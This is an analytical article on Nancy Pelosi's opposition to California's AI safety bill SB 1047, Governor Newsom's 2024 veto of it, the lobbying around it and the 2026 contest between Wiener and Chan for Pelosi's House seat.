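# Nancy Pelosi's role in Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047

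## What was SB 1047, and what did Nancy Pelosi say against it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat representing San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

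Nancy Pelosi represented San Francisco in the US House of Representatives. She had twice served as its Speaker and by 2024 held the honorary title Speaker Emerita. TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’* pointed out that members of Congress have no official say on a state bill. The Legislature votes on it, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Pelosi first opposed the bill publicly in a press release on 16 August (the "August statement" below).

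### The bill in its final form

The duties applied to developers of a "covered model". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

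The bill dealt with "critical harm", which it defined narrowly. This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, and other comparably severe harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

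Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

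The attorney general could also sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. The bill would also have protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state.

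The bill's other main element was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The bill would have created only a consortium to design the cluster, and only if a later budget paid for it. Wiener's press releases overstated this when they spoke of the bill "establishing" CalCompute.

Much of this was milder than what the Legislature had been debating in early August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of one of the bill's co-sponsors, lists the changes. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications. He also dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". Civil penalties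 would apply only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk of it. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent, so people who spent less than that modifying someone else's model would have no duties under the bill.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes its version |
| 15 August | An Assembly committee clears the bill with Wiener's amendments |
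| 16 August | Pelosi issues the August statement |
| 19 and 22 August | The Legislature publishes the amended texts |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16 |
| 29 August | The Senate approves the final version, 30 to 9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches Newsom |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Published counts of the Assembly's vote on 28 August differ. The figures above come from Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy also lists 48 ayes by name. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gave the vote as 41 to 16 in its text and 41 to 9 in a photo caption.

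### The August statement

Pelosi (2024) opened *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* with the federal government's work on AI. She wrote that President Biden had taken the lead and that both chambers of Congress had consulted academics, entrepreneurs and non-profit leaders early on. A bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, was continuing the work. But she wrote that the review still came down to "if and what standards and guardrails should Congress legislate". Congress had not yet decided whether to write rules at all, so a state that waited for it might wait a long time.

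Pelosi said that "many of us in Congress" viewed SB 1047 as "well-intentioned but ill informed". For details, she linked to a letter from Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and to another in which other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Pelosi also called the bill "more harmful than helpful" to the aim of letting California lead in AI while protecting "consumers, data, intellectual property and more". This is an odd standard for judging SB 1047, which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and models out of human control, and hardly touched data or intellectual property. Someone who shared her priorities could fairly say that the bill did little for them, but would need a further argument to show that it did harm.

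That argument came mostly from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Pelosi introduced Li as California's top AI academic and referred anyone looking for "a better path" to her. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted a closing passage in which Pelosi also presented her own position as a defence of small entrepreneurs and academia. Li also had a business interest in the field through her AI start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

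Other researchers of at least equal standing supported the bill, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Bengio made the case again in an article that Fortune (2024) published on 15 August, the day before Pelosi's statement. Pelosi named one expert, but experts disagreed about the bill, so her appeal to expertise settles little.

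Everything Pelosi linked to described a stricter bill than the one then heading for the Assembly floor. Li's article appeared on 6 August, Lofgren's letter on 7 August, and the letter to Newsom on 15 August, all before the committee had approved the amendments.

### The technical case, and the replies to it

Four documents give the detail behind Pelosi's position. Lofgren's letter to Wiener, which the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024) hosts on its Democratic members' site, is the most detailed, and Li's article is the most sweeping. Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa signed the House Democrats' letter of 15 August, but Pelosi did not. According to Government Technology, the eight conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill. PYMNTS quoted their central charge,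 that SB 1047 created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, on 19 August to say that the amendments had not changed their minds.

Two replies answer most of this. Wiener (2024) sent the first, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, to Lofgren on 11 August. The second, *Setting the Record Straight*, came from Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi, its vice president for political affairs, addressed it to Pelosi and the eight signatories the week after Pelosi's statement.

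Lofgren mainly objected that nobody yet knew how to do the testing the bill demanded. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardized test for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She added that the bill would make firms follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet produced.

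Wiener replied that NIST had published a detailed draft in July, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul that they would run such tests. He argued that waiting for complete standards would mean never legislating. The bill's final text supports him on NIST, because it required developers only to "consider" such guidance. Lofgren's wider point still holds, though. In their August letter, she and Eshoo still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", and Gandhi acknowledged that the science was evolving. Lofgren wanted better tests before any legal duty, while Wiener and Gandhi thought a duty of reasonable care would push companies to develop them.

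**Open models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and alter the models. Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate this practice, because programmers would not build on software that someone else could delete. Lofgren made almost the same argument about entrepreneurs. Both were mistaken about the bill. Wiener pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their own possession, and the final text limits the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer". A company that had released its weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

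Their argument about liability was stronger. Lofgren expected that companies would stop publishing their models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. Gandhi answered that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning took over responsibility for the result, and Calvin stressed that the original developer was liable only if its model had materially helped the wrongdoer. Neither reply covers modifications that cost less than $10 million. Developers had to explain in their safety plans how they tested for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. Because a company cannot recall weights it has published, a cautious one could well have kept its largest models closed, though nobody knows how many would have done so. Lofgren and Eshoo were still pressing this point after the amendments.

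Li's warning about universities depends on the same prediction. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold at the time. But she feared that students and researchers would lose the open models they study, and that universities' own models might cross the threshold if public investment grew.

**Present harms.** Li called it most alarming that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. Lofgren added misinformation, environmental damage and lost jobs, and said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Wiener replied that California's Legislature takes up measures one at a time, while Congress often bundles them into one large bill. More than 50 AI bills had started that session and about 30 were still alive, including measures on election deepfakes, automated decisions and the labelling of AI-generated content. He also cited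 OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both said their own models posed a potential threat by helping with biological and chemical weapons.

Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did not address present harms and said the state needed laws on both those harms and the dangers the bill covered. The complaint was therefore correct, but it was a poor reason to reject the bill, because SB 1047 did not block the other bills. The harder disagreement was about evidence, and whether a legislature should act on a danger that developers and security experts foresaw but that had not yet killed anyone.

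**California's economy.** Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, and she pointed to Meta's recent decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and had been wrong. He wrote that moving would not help, since the duties applied to any company doing business in California. His reply deals better with relocation than with companies withholding models, as Meta had done in Europe. On withholding, Gandhi argued that no sensible company would give up California, the world's fifth-largest economy, to avoid a modest compliance cost.

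Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that if only the few giants covered by the bill had to comply, those firms might come to shape the rules in their own favour. This seems to conflict with Li's claim that the bill would fall hardest on "little tech", though both could be true if large companies closed their models and gained influence over the regulator.

Pelosi opened with the question of who should legislate, which the letter to Rivas covered most fully. In it, Lofgren and Eshoo noted that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws when others in Congress wanted to override them. They argued that AI was different because only the federal government could negotiate with other countries, and because careless rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. They also doubted that one state could keep dangerous models away from would-be weapon makers, since someone could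 publish an altered model elsewhere and Californians could download it. For biological and chemical weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical equipment.

Wiener wrote in reply that, apart from its law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". California had acted on privacy and net neutrality because the federal government had not. Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law at any time, and SB 1047 gave way to any federal law that pre-empted it. The bill would therefore not have prevented Congress from writing the federal rules that Pelosi, Lofgren and Eshoo said they wanted, and would have applied until it did.

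Lofgren backed CalCompute and the whistleblower protections from the start. She and Eshoo also welcomed the new public reporting rules and said that Wiener had made "great improvements", but they still judged the amended bill to be against the national interest.

Pelosi also held to her position. On 29 August, the day of the final Senate vote, she said on Forum, the talk programme of the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", and she denied that electoral politics had anything to do with her stance. But her emphasis had changed. Her earlier August statement had opened with the work under way in Congress. In the radio remarks that KQED reported, she said that California, as the birthplace of AI, had the knowledge and the responsibility "to do the right thing", but that this bill "does not do the job". Lofgren and Eshoo had told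 the Legislature to leave the subject to Congress, whereas Pelosi's remarks on Forum left room for a different California law.

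## How did Pelosi's opposition add to the pressure on Newsom?

Once the Legislature had passed SB 1047, only Newsom could stop it, and he had until 30 September to decide. Pelosi was well placed to reach him, since he was a former mayor of her city and Dovere's 2026 CNN report, *Democrats’ internal fights sway the race to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, calls him "a close Pelosi ally". But reporters have established very little about whether she used that relationship against the bill.

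### What journalists reported about her influence

On the day of the veto, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described Pelosi as a "political power broker" who had urged Newsom not to sign. The wording suggests a personal appeal, but Brice did not describe one and may have been summarising the August statement. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) and the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* also named her as an opponent, but attributed to her only the view that the bill could stifle innovation.

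KQED's *California Blinks* came closer to describing private contact, reporting that industry insiders on both sides, local members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied Newsom's office heavily in the month he had to decide. Those members of Congress could include Pelosi, but KQED did not name her. No outlet appears to have reported a call or meeting between Pelosi and Newsom about SB 1047. Allies can talk without reporters finding out, so there may have been one, but the claim that she personally talked him into the veto is a guess.

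The strongest claim for Pelosi's influence appeared in The Guardian in October 2024. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist sympathetic to the bill, wrote that its "death knell probably came from" Pelosi. He offered no evidence from Newsom's office and relied on the order of events, in which the industry attacked the bill, Li repeated the industry's arguments, eight House Democrats asked for a veto, and Pelosi followed. This is weak evidence, because both houses passed the bill comfortably after her statement. If she did doom it, she did so by influencing Newsom, which nobody has documented.

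Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) explained the veto without mentioning Pelosi. It reported that Newsom acted at the urging of an "eclectic mix of critics", including Google, the software organisation Mozilla and the eight House Democrats. Its photograph showed Lofgren and Newsom sitting together at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she had written to ask him for a veto, though they may not have discussed the bill there.

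### What Newsom said before the veto

On 17 September, 12 days before the veto, Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said of AI, according to Bloomberg. He called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical" than SB 1047, and said he was weighing which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. He also mentioned a possible chilling effect on open-source developers, but added "I'm processing that," according to a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by Government Technology.

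In their letter, the House Democrats had drawn the same contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, criticizing the bill for concentrating on "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", according to Roll Call. Newsom may have taken the contrast from the letter or from any of the lobbyists who made similar arguments. Pelosi helped spread the argument by linking to the letter, but Newsom did not need her to find it, because the House Democrats had sent him the letter.

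Backstage at the conference, Newsom listened to two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign the bill. He then told the Los Angeles Times in an interview there that the bill had "created its own weather system" and was a rare case where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

If he meant this literally, late and direct appeals mattered most. Pelosi's reported comments all date from August, before the bill reached his desk. A six-week-old press release would then have counted for little compared with a phone call in the last days, which could have mattered a great deal, but nobody has reported who called last. Newsom also had good reason to sound persuadable before he announced a decision, so the remark may reveal less about how he decided than it seems to.

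In August, Wiener told KQED that Newsom "gives bills a fair shake" and speaks to both supporters and opponents. After the veto, he told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill moved through the Legislature. Wiener had made large changes to the bill partly to improve its chances with Newsom, apparently without learning from Newsom's staff what would satisfy the governor.

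### The rival lobbying

Newsom had several reasons to be wary of the bill before Pelosi opposed it. The Los Angeles Times reported that his ties to the technology industry went back to his years in city government. Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, and the godfather of his oldest child is Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, who interviewed him at Dreamforce. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, said his "favorite word is 'innovation'". In 2023, he also vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in heavy autonomous trucks, and he vetoed a second version the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

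Newsom was sometimes willing to regulate technology companies. He signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of trade groups whose members included Meta and Google, and he signed 17 AI bills in 2024. But SB 1047 was unusually broad, and it applied to the industry he most wanted to keep in California.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California from January to June 2024, on the bill and dozens of other policies. Meta also held events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against the bill.

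Investors also hired people close to Newsom. Lovely reported in The American Prospect in August that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a friend of Newsom's, to lobby him for a veto. Newsom had broken the state's COVID rules by attending Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, formally lobbied in California for the first time and also hired someone with close ties to Newsom.

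The investor Ron Conway had helped Newsom survive the 2021 recall election that followed that dinner. The Los Angeles Times reported that Conway was one of several technology donors who each gave more than $100,000 to keep Newsom in office. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, put his gift at $200,000 and added that he had organised other technology figures against the recall. It ranked him first among the people to whom Newsom owed favours. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece that also favoured the bill, described Conway as close to both Newsom and Pelosi and said he had reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill. The donation is well documented, but the bill's supporters are inferring that Newsom repaid it with a veto.

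The bill had many well-known supporters. More than 100 Hollywood figures, including Mark Hamill and Shonda Rhimes, asked Newsom to sign it, as did SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, and Anthropic wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". According to The Guardian, more than 110 current and former employees of the five leading AI companies backed it, along with Hinton and Bengio.

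These supporters had less influence over Newsom than their prominence suggests. Newsom and Musk were openly hostile to each other by then, after Musk moved to the right and threatened to take his companies out of California. Newsom had just signed bills protecting actors from digital copies of themselves, which was the actors' union's most direct interest in AI, so he could disappoint the union on SB 1047 without having ignored its concerns. The researchers could tell him the danger was serious, but Li and others with impressive credentials were telling him the bill was a mistake.

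Public opinion favoured signing, though the polls were disputed. The California Chamber of Commerce told voters that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, then found 46 percent opposed and 28 percent in favour. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers of very expensive models. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll with wording agreed on by supporters and an opponent of the bill found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. This is the best of the polls, and it makes it hard to argue that Newsom was following the voters.

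Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry, so a veto may have looked safer when so many companies were calling the bill dangerous. Other Democratic governors friendly to the industry were similarly cautious about AI bills that year, even without Pelosi as an ally. Pluribus News reported that Jared Polis of Colorado signed one reluctantly and that Ned Lamont of Connecticut effectively killed another by threatening a veto.

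### How her stand could have counted

Pelosi could still have made the veto easier. This is an inference from her position and the timing, since Newsom is not reported to have credited her.

The most plausible effect of Pelosi's opposition was to give Newsom political cover. He was about to veto a bill that his own party had written and passed, and critics already accused him of siding too often with large technology companies. After the veto, one of the bill's co-sponsors blamed a "deep pocketed tech industry". With Pelosi against the bill, Newsom could point to the best-known Democrat in Wiener's own city and say that the party was divided. He would also have understood that she did not oppose it lightly. The American Prospect wrote that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill.

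But Newsom already had much of this cover. The House Democrats had written to him first, and the signatories included Lofgren, a specialist in technology policy, and Khanna, a prominent progressive. KQED reported that San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, had also written publicly that the bill needed more work. Without Pelosi, Newsom could still have said that Democrats disagreed about the bill.

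Pelosi's opposition mainly drew more public attention to the congressional letter against the bill. She was far better known than its eight signatories. The Voice of San Francisco called her the party's most powerful legislator, and she was the only politician Bloomberg named in its list of the bill's opponents. Her fame would have made less difference to Newsom than to the public, because he had received the letter himself.

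Her opposition may also have mattered because of donors. Newsom was widely thought to want the presidency, and a candidate for national office would want the goodwill of both Pelosi and Democratic donors. But donors could have swayed Newsom without her. If Conway and other investors pressed both politicians, that pressure could explain both Pelosi's statement and Newsom's veto, and she would look influential because she spoke first.

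### The dispute over her motives

Pelosi's intervention surprised the bill's supporters, and several of them looked for a reason beyond the one she gave. The most common theory was that she wanted to weaken Wiener as a candidate for her seat. In 2024 many people in San Francisco expected him to run for it when she retired, and expected her daughter Christine to run against him. A defeat on his most prominent bill would deny him an achievement to campaign on. Astral Codex Ten cited unnamed insiders who said Pelosi was waging a "shadow campaign" against him.

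Pelosi rejected this on Forum. KQED reported that Politico had published the story first, and Pelosi said of Politico's journalists, "They don't know what they're talking about." Her denial is weak evidence, since she would be expected to deny such a motive whether or not she had it. But the case against her rests on opportunity and some anonymous opinion, and nobody has produced a message or a named witness to support it.

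Another theory was that Pelosi opposed the bill because of money. Astral Codex Ten offered what it called the boring explanation, that she represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors who invested in technology. This probably describes the people she heard from. The American Prospect reported that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received about $4.2 million from leading AI companies, AI investors and software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill, but it gave no equivalent figure for Pelosi.

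Pelosi's financial disclosure for 2023 showed that her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In June and July 2024 her husband, Paul, bought 20,000 Nvidia shares for about $2.4 million, and in July he sold Microsoft shares worth about $2.1 million. When Lovely asked about a conflict of interest for a Guardian article, her spokesperson said that she owned no stocks herself and had "no prior knowledge or subsequent involvement in any transactions".

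That answer addresses who made the trades, but the conflict remains because her household stood to gain if AI companies did well. However, a financial interest in AI did not reliably predict people's views on SB 1047. Musk owned an AI company and supported the bill, and Anthropic, which would have had to comply with it, leaned in favour. One state's safety rules also probably would not have moved the share prices of four of the world's largest companies enough to explain her statement.

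Pelosi's earlier support for Wiener complicates all of these theories. In September 2018 she appeared beside him in San Francisco to support his bill on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. She praised his "great leadership" and said she hoped the governor would sign the bill, according to her office's *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018). She was delighted that California would set an example for the rest of the country.

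So in 2018 Pelosi had no general objection to state technology laws, or to Wiener. A critic could say she changed her mind when he became a rival, or when the regulation threatened AI companies instead of broadband providers. But the federal situation had also changed. In 2018 the Trump administration had just repealed the national net neutrality rules, and California was restoring them at the state level. By 2024 a Democratic president was working on AI, and Pelosi could hope for federal rules she liked.

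Pelosi was also somewhat consistent in whom she trusted. At the 2018 event she called Eshoo "the queen of net neutrality" and credited her with winning the federal rules. Six years later Eshoo signed the letter against SB 1047, and Pelosi linked to it. Both times Pelosi took the same side as a Silicon Valley colleague who knew the subject better than she did. This explains her stand at least as well as the rivalry does, and it is based on her public statements. She may also have had the other motives, since a politician can believe an argument and benefit from it.

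### The 2026 House race

In 2026, people who suspected a personal motive found more reasons for their suspicion. Wiener announced his campaign for Pelosi's seat before she had said she would retire. Dovere reported that Wiener's years of preparing to run had come to annoy her. Wiener said that their relationship had become "a little bit strained" as he made clear that he would run and would not step aside for Christine Pelosi. She ran for his state Senate seat instead.

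Pelosi said in November 2025 that she did not plan to endorse anyone. By the following spring she was appearing at events for Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, and she endorsed Chan in May. Wiener led the June primary with 40.7 percent to Chan's 29.7 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *As Pelosi’s exit nears, San Francisco Democratic candidates fight* (2026), and both advanced to the November election. Pelosi kept campaigning for Chan. When Wiener's campaign released an AI chatbot that imitated Chan and attacked her record, Pelosi called it a "gross misuse" of the technology. The campaign took it down and Wiener apologised.

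Wiener won the race to succeed Pelosi. Chan, whom Pelosi supported, conceded on 4 November, when Wiener led by 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent with an estimated 57 percent of the votes counted (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). CBS News also projected his victory (*San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million of spending in Wiener's favour and $5 million in Chan's.

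Wiener did run for Pelosi's seat, as some people had predicted in 2024, but this is weak evidence that she opposed his bill for that reason. The clearest causes of the strain between them arose from the campaign itself, as Wiener described it. He decided to run before Pelosi had announced her retirement, and he refused to make way for Christine. The dispute over SB 1047 may have helped cause the bad feeling that people later used to explain it. Pelosi also had other reasons to prefer Chan. An ally told Dovere that Pelosi liked Chan, saw her as a similar kind of coalition builder, and was very aware that San Francisco had lost several prominent women who represented it.

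When Dovere wrote, shortly before the primary, Newsom was staying neutral, even though his close ally Pelosi plainly preferred Chan, whom she had not yet formally endorsed. Newsom also praised Wiener as "a bit of a legend" for his ability to get bills through.

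## Did Newsom's veto message repeat Pelosi's arguments?

Newsom gave his official reasons in a three-page letter to the State Senate. Some of his wording matches Pelosi's August statement, and more of it matches the letters she linked to. But his main objection was that the bill ignored smaller models, and he rejected the view that California should leave the subject to Congress.

### The veto message

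Newsom (2024) began by briefly describing the bill and noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He praised the Legislature for sending him "several thoughtful proposals" on current risks, including deepfakes, misinformation and threats to infrastructure.

He then asked whether the law should pick out models by their cost and computing power, as SB 1047 did, or by the risks they pose. Newsom thought the bill's approach could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He called the bill "well-intentioned" but objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold large systems to strict standards even for "the most basic functions".

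A supporter of the bill could have written much of the rest. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". But he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning a study of how AI's capabilities are developing. He cited work under way at NIST's US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies, and promised to keep working on legislation.

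### Shared wording

Gandhi described Pelosi's statement as "reiterating many of the same points" as the House Democrats' letter, so the congressional letters belong in the comparison too.

| Point | Veto message | August statement | Congressional letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's motives | "Well-intentioned" | "Well-intentioned but ill informed" | Lofgren was confident of his "good intentions" |
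| State of the field | AI is "still in its infancy" | Links to the letters | The science of AI safety is "still in its infancy" |
| Evidence | Rules need "empirical evidence and science" | Recommends Li's advice | The bill lacks "a sound evidentiary basis" |
| Who should legislate | California, alone if necessary | Opens with the work of Congress | California should defer to Congress |
| Smaller developers | Their models may be as dangerous | Wants to protect small entrepreneurs | Small firms need ways to comply |
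| Open models | No mention | Refers readers to Li, who feared for them | A central objection |

The closest verbal match is with Lofgren. In her letter of 7 August from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, she told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words about the AI Safety Institute's guidance. The phrase is long enough to suggest that whoever drafted the veto message had read Lofgren or someone quoting her, though two writers could have arrived at it separately. It may have reached Newsom's staff through the House Democrats' letter, since the passages that Roll Call quoted from that letter closely follow Lofgren's. If Newsom borrowed the phrase, it came from one of these letters and not from Pelosi's own statement.

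"Well-intentioned" is much weaker evidence, because people often say it out of courtesy about bills they oppose. Two technology trade groups, SIIA and CTA, used it in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), sent to Newsom on 30 August. They also wrote that ways of measuring AI safety "remain in their infancy" and recommended relying on the AI Safety Institute. Their letter linked to the House Democrats' letter, so they may have picked up some of this language there. Li had called the bill "well-meaning" in commentary that the state chamber of commerce quoted on 9 August (CalChamber, 2024).

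Newsom also used "infancy" differently. Lofgren and the trade groups meant that nobody yet knew how to test models reliably, and they argued that the state should therefore not require testing. Newsom applied the word to the technology itself, and concluded that rules must be able to adapt as it changes.

The figure of 32 companies cannot be traced to Pelosi either. She gave no number in the Forum remarks that KQED quoted. The bill's three co-sponsors used the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto would set back responsible AI development around the world. They published this after the veto and could have taken the figure from Newsom, but they credited a Forbes list that he had not mentioned, so they probably already knew the figure.

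On the need for evidence, the similarity extends from Newsom's wording to his actions. Lofgren had asked the Legislature to put the bill "aside for further study", and Lofgren and Eshoo later complained of "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. Newsom vetoed the bill and commissioned a study. Pelosi's complaint that the bill was "ill informed" is similar, but it is too general to show where he got the idea.

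He also gave Li, the expert Pelosi had recommended, a leading part in that study. On the day of the veto, his office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that Li would help the state develop "workable guardrails", along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

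Newsom did not need Pelosi to introduce him to Li, although turning to her looks like following Pelosi's advice. The announcement said the project built on a partnership that followed his 2023 executive order on AI, and Li said her Stanford institute looked forward to a "continued partnership" with the state. Pelosi and Newsom could each have turned to Li because she was the best-known AI researcher in California who opposed the bill.

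### Where Newsom disagreed

Newsom disagreed most clearly on whether California should defer to Congress. In a letter they copied to him, Lofgren and Eshoo had argued that states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts" on the subjects SB 1047 covered. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

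In a release from House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren nevertheless welcomed the veto as support for her view that rules should rest on "empirical data". She also repeated that the federal government should handle the issue.

Pelosi's position was less fixed than Lofgren's. Newsom's statement that California "will not abandon its responsibility" was closer to Pelosi's remarks on Forum, where she also spoke of the state's responsibility, than to the letters she had promoted.

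He also left out the argument that Li and Lofgren had pressed hardest. The veto message does not mention open models or liability for other people's misuse of them. Nor does it mention start-ups, competition with China or companies leaving the state. Newsom had raised the possible chilling effect on open-source developers only 12 days earlier, so he knew the argument when he left it out. The closest he came to any of these points was a brief warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

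Newsom's complaint about smaller models is hard to reconcile with Pelosi's case. Some of the small entrepreneurs and academics she wanted to protect build the smaller, specialised models that he thought might be dangerous, so a law that answered his objection would have put duties on them. Lofgren and Eshoo came a little closer to his view when they urged legislators to find ways for small firms "to safely comply with the same requirements as large firms". But they were worried that large firms would dominate the market, and did not argue that small models were dangerous.

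Opponents in the technology world had made an argument closer to Newsom's. In a joint letter on the website of NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, the signatories told Newsom that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that it was a mistake to regulate the technology instead of "harmful applications". If Newsom took his main objection from anyone, these critics are more likely sources than Pelosi.

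### Whether Newsom meant it

Several of the bill's supporters, including Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the objection about smaller models was insincere. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered smaller models. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether "one single person in the state of California" believed the explanation. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener summed up the governor's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

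The critics are probably right on the narrow point. Newsom had publicly worried about the bill's effect on innovation, and lower thresholds would have covered more developers. He could also have asked Wiener to widen the bill while the Legislature was still considering it, but Wiener says Newsom did not.

A more charitable reading, which removes the contradiction Wiener saw, is that Newsom wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of models. A news report that Mowshowitz quoted gave the examples of a small model that might help run an electrical grid or handle medical records and a large one that answers routine customer questions. Someone who thinks danger depends on use can object that SB 1047 missed the small model and overburdened the large one.

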